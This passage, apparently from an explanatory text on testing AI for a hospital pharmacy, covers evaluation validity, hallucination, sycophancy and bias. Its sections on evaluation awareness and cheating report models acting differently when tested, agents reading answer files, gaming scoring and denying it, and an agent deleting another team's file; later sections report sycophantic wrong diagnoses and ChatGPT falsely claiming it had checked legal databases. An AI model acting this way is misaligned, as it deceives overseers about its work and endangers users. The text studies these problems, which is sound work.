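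In the pharmacy, the most likely substitute for testing the model on the task itself is a pharmacology exam. A model that does well on the exam has shown that it can recall textbook facts, usually when the relevant details have already been picked out for it. The hospital also needs it to account for a particular patient's age and kidney function, so the exam is indirect evidence at best.

### Models that recognise a test

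Test results are useful only if the system behaves the same way after the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can tell when they are being tested, explains that a model that recognizes a test may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

There is good evidence that models carry information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. This does not prove that the models behaved differently as a result. The classifiers may also have picked up superficial differences, since test questions often have a distinctive format.

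*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, distinguishes between detecting a test, reacting to its format and changing one's behaviour. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A supplier who says its model "shows no evaluation awareness" would need to specify this too.

The hospital can reduce the problem by making the test look like ordinary work. It can send test questions through the pharmacy's own software, in the usual format, mixed in with real requests. After the test, it can check a random sample of live answers. A clear rise in errors would suggest that the test conditions had affected the system's answers, although a change in the questions could also cause the rise.

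### Models that cheat

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task, for example by finding the answers or tampering with the scoring. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports an audit of all 1,518 runs in a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but only 26.1 per cent when passes that involved cheating were excluded. Some agents looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the testing system.

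The agents' cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the strictest anti-cheating instructions, which threatened automatic failure. However, Kouremetis found that anti-cheating instructions made four of the models cheat more.

Government testers have met the same problem. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI systems, found both leaked solutions and attempts to game the scoring in its own tests of agents. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. Asking a model whether it cheated is therefore a poor substitute for reading the logs. The institute counts an action as cheating if the rules forbid it or it goes outside the scope of the task. It searches the logs with a language model that can miss cases,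 so its figures are lower bounds.

The rate at which agents cheat varies greatly between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 per cent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

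These differences are large enough to affect a choice between models, but it is easy to read too much into the low figures. Runs of the same scenario are correlated, so 25 scenarios provide little more evidence than 25 single cases, however often Gray Swan repeats them. If a model never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios, the upper bound on the share of such scenarios in which it would cheat would still be about 11 per cent.

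Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. If test runs share a memory or a folder, one cheat can spoil many of them, and the results are no longer independent.

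A model that only returns "interaction" or "no interaction" has few opportunities to cheat. If it can also search files, the hospital should keep the answer key where the model can't access it, clear the model's memory between runs and read a sample of the logs. Leaks and cheating make a system look better than it is, so evidence of either would give the pharmacy reason to doubt a passing result but not a failing one.

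### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has long tested treatments that nobody fully understands, and some writers want AI tested the same way. Carissa Véliz's *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (Harvard Business Review, 2021) proposes randomised controlled trials for algorithms. Véliz worries that an algorithm's predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a bank refuses loans to people whom an algorithm scores badly, the refusals may cause the money troubles the algorithm predicted. A trial can reveal such effects because it compares what happens with and without the algorithm.

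In 2019 the philosopher Alex London drew a related parallel between AI and drugs. Doctors often prescribe a drug without knowing how it works, and they are justified in doing so when trials have shown that it works. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, accept the comparison as a source of ideas but deny that the methods of drug trials can be applied to AI unchanged. They point out that a trial tests a drug at certain doses, in certain patients and for certain outcomes, and that its result is a guide only to similar cases. They recommend documenting AI systems in a similar way, by recording the conditions in which a system works, how well it performs and what it is for.

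In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that benchmarks can establish an AI system's safety as crash tests do for cars and trials do for drugs. Their objection is stronger against the comparison with cars. Physics gives engineers reason to expect that a car that protects its passengers at one speed will also do so at a lower speed, whereas a model that handles a difficult drug pair may still fail on an easy one. The objection is weaker against the comparison with drugs, because trials often succeed without much theory. But patients are biologically similar in ways that help doctors to generalise, and a drug's composition stays the same from year to year, while a supplier can change a model overnight. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

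The pharmacy's 1,000 questions measure how often the model is wrong, but not whether patients do better when pharmacists use it. Drug regulation, as Benamouzig and Carpenter describe it in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, involves learning about both benefits and risks and then weighing them. Grote and colleagues think trials are ideally the way to find out whether a system improves doctors' decisions, but they warn that such trials raise problems of method that drug trials don't. One difficulty is that a pharmacist who takes the model's advice knows she has it, so the hospital can't use a placebo.

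Such trials are still possible. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one with 80,033 women who had breast cancer screening. Either two human readers or one reader with an AI system examined each woman's scans. The two groups had similar cancer detection rates, and the readers' workload was much lower with the AI system. The hospital could likewise randomly assign shifts to work with or without the model, then compare missed interactions and delays. Serious harm from an interaction is rare, so the hospital would probably have to pool its results with those of many others.

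## Hallucination

The pharmacy's test measured how often "no interaction" was wrong, but pharmacists may also ask the model for its reasons. If one asks why two drugs are safe together, the model might cite a 2019 trial that never took place, with authors, journal and page numbers. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a generative system presents as fact.

### False statements and unsupported ones

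A statement can be unsupported by its source without being false. Suppose the hospital's software gives the model the handbook entry for each pair of drugs, and the model summarises it. If the summary adds a correct fact that the entry doesn't contain, that fact is true but unsupported. If the entry is out of date and the model repeats it faithfully, the summary is false even though the entry supports it. A pharmacist who compares the summary with the entry will notice the added fact but not the outdated information.

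Researchers define hallucination differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. An earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala defined hallucination without reference to truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it counted as a fact anything that belonged to the kind of documents the model learned from, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement missing from Wikipedia. A buyer told that a model hallucinates 2 per cent of the time should therefore ask whether the testers compared its statements with the world or with a set of documents.

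### Why training produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that the model will generate some errors even if the text contains none. Their argument links generating statements to the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Let |V| be the number of valid statements, err the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv the share of test statements it misclassifies. Then

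err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

Birthdays show why the inequality holds. If the model hasn't learned most people's birthdays, the true dates fall below the threshold along with the false ones. When δ is small, the model generates statements from below the threshold about as often as they occur in real text. Those in real text are all true, but there are 364 false dates for each true one, so most of the below-threshold statements the model generates are false. The factor of 2 is there because valid statements make up half of the test. Each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5 per cent. A model that misclassifies 10 per cent of the test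 will therefore give false birthdays in at least 19 per cent of its responses, minus δ.

A model can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen it in training. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a correction for the size of the training data, so it is about 18 per cent with 100 million training examples and below 8 per cent with a million.

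This theory explains the invented trial better than it explains a wrong "no interaction". Page numbers follow no pattern, and many articles are rarely cited, but drugs of the same family often interact in similar ways, which a model can learn. "No interaction" also has only one alternative, so |E| is 1 and the inequality above no longer guarantees any errors. For such questions, Kalai and colleagues prove separately that the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve.

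Some errors have causes other than a missing fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly, so the fault lay in the V3 model. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text.

Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

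### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, and use benchmarks to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave full marks for a correct answer and no marks for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing on these benchmarks can raise a score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

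*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Their remedy is to state a penalty for mistakes in the question itself. Suppose we want an answer only if the model is more than t likely to be right. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

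p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70 per cent likely can expect to lose 0.2.

The pharmacy's costs lead to the same rule. If the model abstains, the pharmacist makes a check that costs 5. A correct answer saves that 5, while a wrong one costs 500, which is 495 more than the check. The loss from a wrong answer is therefore 99 times the saving from a correct one. This matches the penalty of 99 for t = 0.99, which corresponds to the 1 per cent limit.

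When Kalai and colleagues told four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty for a wrong answer, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. They also found that a simple method for reducing errors lowered scores under ordinary grading but raised them when the question stated the penalty. This result supports their claim that current benchmarks discourage developers from adopting such methods, but it does not show how much hallucination would fall if the benchmarks changed. Users also seldom state a penalty when they ask a question.

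### When fluency stops being a sign of knowledge

A clinical trial invented by an AI system reads just like a real one. A pharmacist who knows this has an undercutting defeater, meaning she can no longer treat an answer's detail and good writing as reasons to believe it, though the answer may still be correct.

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that the problem extends to most of the ways in which people judge unfamiliar sources:

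| What people go by | Why it often works | Why Magnus thinks it fails for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Established sources care whether they are right | A chatbot has no concern for truth |
| Style | People who write like physicists have usually learned some physics | A chatbot can write in an expert's style whether or not the content is true |
| Plausibility | Sincere speakers mark their guesses as guesses | A chatbot presents guesses and facts alike, so only absurd answers stand out |
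| A check on familiar ground | A source's knowledge rarely runs out just where the reader's does | Success on one topic is little guide to the next |
| Agreement between sources | Separate sources seldom share a mistake | Asking the same chatbot again adds little |

Magnus's example of the fourth concerns inductive risk, which Rudner and Douglas wrote about. ChatGPT could describe inductive risk well, but when Magnus asked about the related "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", it once credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who had tested ChatGPT on inductive risk would have wrongly trusted its answer about the thesis.

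Magnus overstates the case against giving error rates for chatbots. He thinks such rates make no sense because suppliers keep changing the chatbots and the answers depend on the topic and wording. That is a good objection to a single rate for all conversations, but a much weaker one to a rate for a hospital that fixes the model's version, accepts only drug names from a list and tests a random sample of real questions. He also maintains that a chatbot has a model only of language. His argument about style works without that claim, as long as false answers are as fluent as true ones.

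Magnus's examples come mostly from 2023, when ChatGPT often couldn't look anything up. Many tools now search documents and link to them. If the pharmacist follows a link to the handbook and reads the entry, she relies on the handbook's authority rather than the chatbot's. Magnus asks why anyone who consults ordinary sources would also need a chatbot. One answer is that finding the right page can take far longer than reading it.

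A link to a source helps only if somebody can use it to check the claim. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) requires that users be able to tell whether a source supports the specific statement, see why the system selected it, and challenge the result. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering, and found that they hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools date from 2024 and newer ones may do much better, but an answer can still link to a real case that does not support its claim.

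Links are also better evidence for some answers than for others. A pharmacist can establish that two drugs interact from one handbook entry. To support an answer of "no interaction", she needs to know that the search covered the right sources and missed nothing, which she can't learn from a link to a single page.

### What one invention implies for the rest

When a pharmacist discovers one invented citation, she has reason to doubt the others. How much reason depends on what she believed before. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the tool is a poor one that invents 10 per cent of its citations, and that otherwise it invents 0.1 per cent. She checks one citation at random and finds that it doesn't exist. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tool is poor is now

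(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.84.

One invented citation raises the probability that the tool is poor from 5 to about 84 per cent, and the chance that the next citation is invented from 0.6 to 8.4 per cent. It would then take about 45 genuine citations in a row to bring the probability of a poor tool back down to 5 per cent.

The calculation depends on how she found the invented citation. If she checked 100 citations and only that one was invented, the probability that the tool is poor falls to about 0.02 per cent, because a poor tool would have invented about ten. For the same reason, a newspaper story about one invented citation is weak evidence of how often a tool invents them when millions of people use it and only its failures make news.

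She also has to decide whether the invented citations are a reason to doubt the model's classifications. The calculation concerns citations, and a model that invents page numbers may still classify drug pairs well. The hospital can check by comparing the error rate for answers with invented citations to the rate for answers with genuine ones.

### Current rates and what they leave out

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. According to its *AA-Omniscience*, the test originally had 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The rates below come from the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and *AA-Omniscience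 v1.1* for the two Gemini models.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, and calculates it by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were wrong, partly right or declined. Because correct answers are left out, the figure does not mean that 59 per cent of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a rate of 100 per cent, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second for accuracy on this test.

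A user needs to know what share of the answers a model gives are wrong. One can estimate this from the company's net score, which is the percentage of questions the model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. If a is the share it gets right and h is its guessing rate, the share of the remaining questions it answers wrongly, the net score is a − h(1 − a). Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 implies about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, while Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. About 7 per cent of the answers Carbon gives are therefore wrong, compared with 21 per cent for Opus 5.5, even though Opus 5.5 gets more questions right.

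Both models far exceed the pharmacy's limit, but the test uses deliberately hard recall questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Carbon now gives about 13 right answers for every wrong one.

A developer's own figure may be quite different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent about three hours later. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent at the same time. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate.

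### Invented citations in court

Courts have had to decide what duties people have to others when they use a tool that may invent its sources. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. According to Magnus, one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access.

Such cases have continued despite the publicity. In July 2026 an appeal court penalised a lawyer for fake citations, which it suspected came from AI, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline (Human Resources Director, *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal*, 2026). In October a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case (Law360,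 *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware ruling that November. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct by filing a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

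Judges in these cases treat the duty to verify much as some philosophers treat a normative defeater, which is evidence that a person ought to have had. A lawyer may sincerely believe that a case exists, but had a duty to do the search that would have shown it doesn't. The Delaware judge could find that the local counsel failed in this duty while accepting that he was less to blame. The parallel is limited because courts punish lawyers for what they file, not what they believe.

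### Checking sources, comparing answers and abstaining

The most direct remedy is to check the source. Software can confirm that a cited article exists, which catches invented citations. A person then has to read the passage to see whether it supports the statement, is current, and applies to this patient. Checking every citation, however thoroughly, will not reveal a study that the model left out.

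Good links strengthen the case for checking by making it easier. If they reduce the pharmacist's burden of confirming an answer from 5 to 1, and the check catches every error, relying on the answer unchecked is worthwhile only when the error rate is below 1/500, or 0.2 per cent. The tool therefore has to be more accurate before she can reasonably skip the check.

A second remedy is to ask the same question several times. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, its invented answers often differ from one attempt to the next, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. From the scores in the 2026 article, one can work out the results for two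 of the models:

| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and one third of Claude Opus 4.5's, but it also suppressed some correct answers. More than a third of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 still gave were wrong, because a model can make the same mistake consistently.

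Repeating a question does not expose a mistake that the system makes every time, and such mistakes could make the method useless to the pharmacy. Of the 1,000 "no interaction" answers in its test, 30 were wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that repeating the questions exposes 20 of these errors and also flags 50 correct answers. The remaining 930 answers contain ten errors, a rate of just under 1.1 per cent. Checking the 70 flagged answers costs 350 and the ten undetected errors cost 5,000, for a total of 5,350. Checking all 1,000 answers would cost 5,000, so the pharmacist should still check them all.

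Searching for documents before answering also reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Graders can change this, as in a legal benchmark from Artificial Analysis that gives no credit to work containing a serious hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

This grading is meant to reduce hallucination by encouraging the model to abstain. That works only if the model abstains on the questions it would get wrong, which depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If it abstains too often, it saves the pharmacist little work, and she may stop using it or start pressing it for answers. The hospital's software also has to show abstentions clearly. If the screen shows only warnings and stays blank when the model returns "I don't know", a hurried pharmacist will probably read the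 blank as "no interaction".

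## Systematic bias

The pharmacy's 3 per cent error rate came from 30 wrong answers among 1,000. How much that figure tells a pharmacist about her next patient depends on which questions the model got wrong. Suppose she sorts the invented results by kidney disease:

| Patients | "No interaction" answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Without kidney disease | 900 | 18 | 2% |
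| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The average error rate differs from the rate in either group. If the 30 errors had fallen at random, the chance of 12 or more landing among the 100 kidney patients would be less than one in 10,000. Relying on an unchecked answer costs 60 for a kidney patient and 10 for anyone else, while a check costs 5. The average also depends on the mix of patients. If kidney patients made up three in ten questions instead of one in ten, the average would rise to 5 per cent, even though the error rate within each group would stay the same.

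Systematic bias can also take the form of error that leans one way on every kind of case, like a bathroom scale that always reads too heavy. If each reading has a constant lean b and a random error with variance σ², the average of n independent readings has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

If each reading has a bias of b = 1 and independent random error with standard deviation σ = 2, the mean squared error of the average falls from 5 for one reading to 1.04 for 100, but never below 1. Averaging more readings reduces the random error but not the bias. Likewise, a drug model biased towards answering "no interaction" will keep missing interactions however often the pharmacist asks. An overall error rate hides this bias because it counts missed interactions and false alarms alike.

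Evidence of either form of bias is an undercutting defeater. A pharmacist who knows that the system's error rate differs between groups of patients can no longer infer a kidney patient's risk from the average. She also can't assume that errors cancel out once she knows that they tend in one direction. Because of the generality problem, anyone can divide patients into groups in countless ways, so a division matters only if the groups' error rates differ enough to change what she should do.

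### How cost stood in for need

In the 2010s, American health systems used commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. The industry estimated that these tools scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They had access to its inputs, its scores and records of what later happened to the patients, which is unusual for outside researchers.

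Researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

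The developer had left race out of the inputs. The bias came from the label, which is the outcome the developer trained the algorithm to predict. In this case, the label was the patient's medical costs. Insurers record costs precisely, and sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer's team suggests that poverty, distrust and doctors' attitudes all reduced the care Black patients received. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore understated their needs, a problem researchers call label bias.

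Testing the algorithm against the same costs could not reveal the bias. Among the highest 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the scores predicted costs about equally well for both. Suppose two patients each need 10 units of care, but the records show 10 for one and 8 for the other. Tested against those records, a model that predicts 10 and 8 gets full marks, while a model that correctly predicts 10 for both loses marks on the second patient. Adding more records of the same kind wouldn't help. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity test.

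Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the fault because they had another measure of health, based on diagnoses and laboratory results. They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in the label they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the original bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black; the share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

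The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The day after the study appeared, New York regulators wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth, telling it to prove that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review.

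US regulations now prohibit the health organisations they cover from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. The text in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, as it stood in February 2026, also requires reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and similar traits. Checking the inputs for race would not have exposed the fault in the cost-based algorithm.

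The pharmacy would repeat the mistake if it tested the model against its own incident reports. If staff seldom record harm to patients who speak little English, some dangerous pairs will appear safe for those patients, and the model will be scored as correct when it misses them.

### Unequal answers from language models

The clearest evidence that language models are unequally accurate comes from comparisons between languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested up to 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, with two experts reviewing every translation. On questions with fixed answers, average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) also reported worse answers for people with weaker English, less education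 or origins outside the United States.

The five proprietary models had much smaller gaps, of 1.9 to 5.5 points, between languages with plentiful digital text and those with less. Models with similar average scores can have very different gaps. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, scored 65.0 and 65.3 per cent overall, but their gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points.

The evidence about patients is more mixed. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, gave five models descriptions of emergency patients based on hospital records, then changed each patient's gender and first name. The urgency score changed in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, but frequent changes did not always favour one gender. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, while Nemotron 3 Super, whose scores changed most often, rated each as less urgent almost equally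 often.

The same two researchers found far smaller differences in pain care. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, comparing their answers about patients of different races and sexes with their answers about a White man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and they could rule out any difference in rated pain larger than one point out of ten. The opioid results were less conclusive, because one part of the study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Differences between models were far larger, with the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose for the same White male patients ranging from 6 to 93 per cent.

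Research on how models treat job applicants is also unsettled. Reviewing earlier work, Young and Matthews describe an audit of 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White-sounding women's names. They also describe a study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. A supplier's evidence that a model treats groups equally in one task is therefore weak evidence that it does so in another.

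### Why a second answer may not be a check

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, so the direction of the bias depends on who is asking. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the wrong diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations, and in 32.1 per cent when it was close to the right one. In these close cases, the rate was 10.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemma 3 27B accepted invented diseases half the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

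Simulated patients who expressed doubt without suggesting a diagnosis changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who did suggest one. So if a pharmacist asks "are you sure?" and the answer changes, the change may reflect her doubt rather than a fault in the first answer.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open models and found lower rates of sycophancy. The models abandoned a correct answer for the user's false claim in 6.99 per cent of follow-ups, and accepted the claim in 2.53 per cent of trials where it came with the original question. The odds of a model giving in during a follow-up were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the follow-up rate only from 7.80 to 6.30 per cent. A hospital should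 therefore not assume that staff credentials or a handbook entry in the prompt will prevent sycophancy.

A model's agreement supports a belief only to the extent that the model is more likely to agree when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that when a pharmacist asks a neutral question, a model answers "no interaction" for 95 per cent of safe drug pairs and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. That answer multiplies the odds that a pair is safe by 95/20, or 4.75. If she first writes that the pair looks safe to her, and the model then gives the same answer for about 80 per cent of dangerous pairs and still 95 per cent of safe ones, its answer multiplies the odds by only 95/80, or about 1.2, and so adds little support to her initial view.

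Asking a similar model is a weak check for a different reason. If two models each get 3 per cent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.09 per cent. If each model's errors split between patients as they do in the pharmacy, both will be wrong on

0.1 × 0.12² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0018,

or 0.18 per cent, even if their errors are independent within each group. The figure could be as high as 3 per cent if both models learned the same mistakes from the same texts. Ping and colleagues found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models, which suggests that some questions mislead many models, though they did not measure shared errors directly. A handbook, or a colleague who hasn't seen the model's answer, is a better check.

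### Which disparity matters

When a system performs differently for two groups, people can disagree about whether it is unfair because they are measuring different things. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how the two findings are connected.

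Suppose a tool flags people for a condition in two groups of 300. The base rate, the share of people who have the condition, is 50 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other. In both groups the tool misses 30 per cent of those with the condition, and its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 60 per cent.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 150 | 90 |
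| Rightly flagged | 105 | 63 |
| All flagged | 175 | 105 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 42 |
| People without the condition | 150 | 210 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the tool wrongly flags. To derive it in general, let p be the base rate, m the share missed and v the precision. The tool rightly flags a share p(1 − m) of the whole group. For every v right flags there are 1 − v wrong ones, so it wrongly flags a share p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. Dividing by 1 − p, the share without the condition, gives

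false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If a tool has the same precision (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and the same miss rate (the share of reoffenders it fails to flag) for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false-positive rates must differ, unless it makes no false alarms or catches nobody. In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so with equal precision, the false-positive rates, the miss rates or both had to differ.

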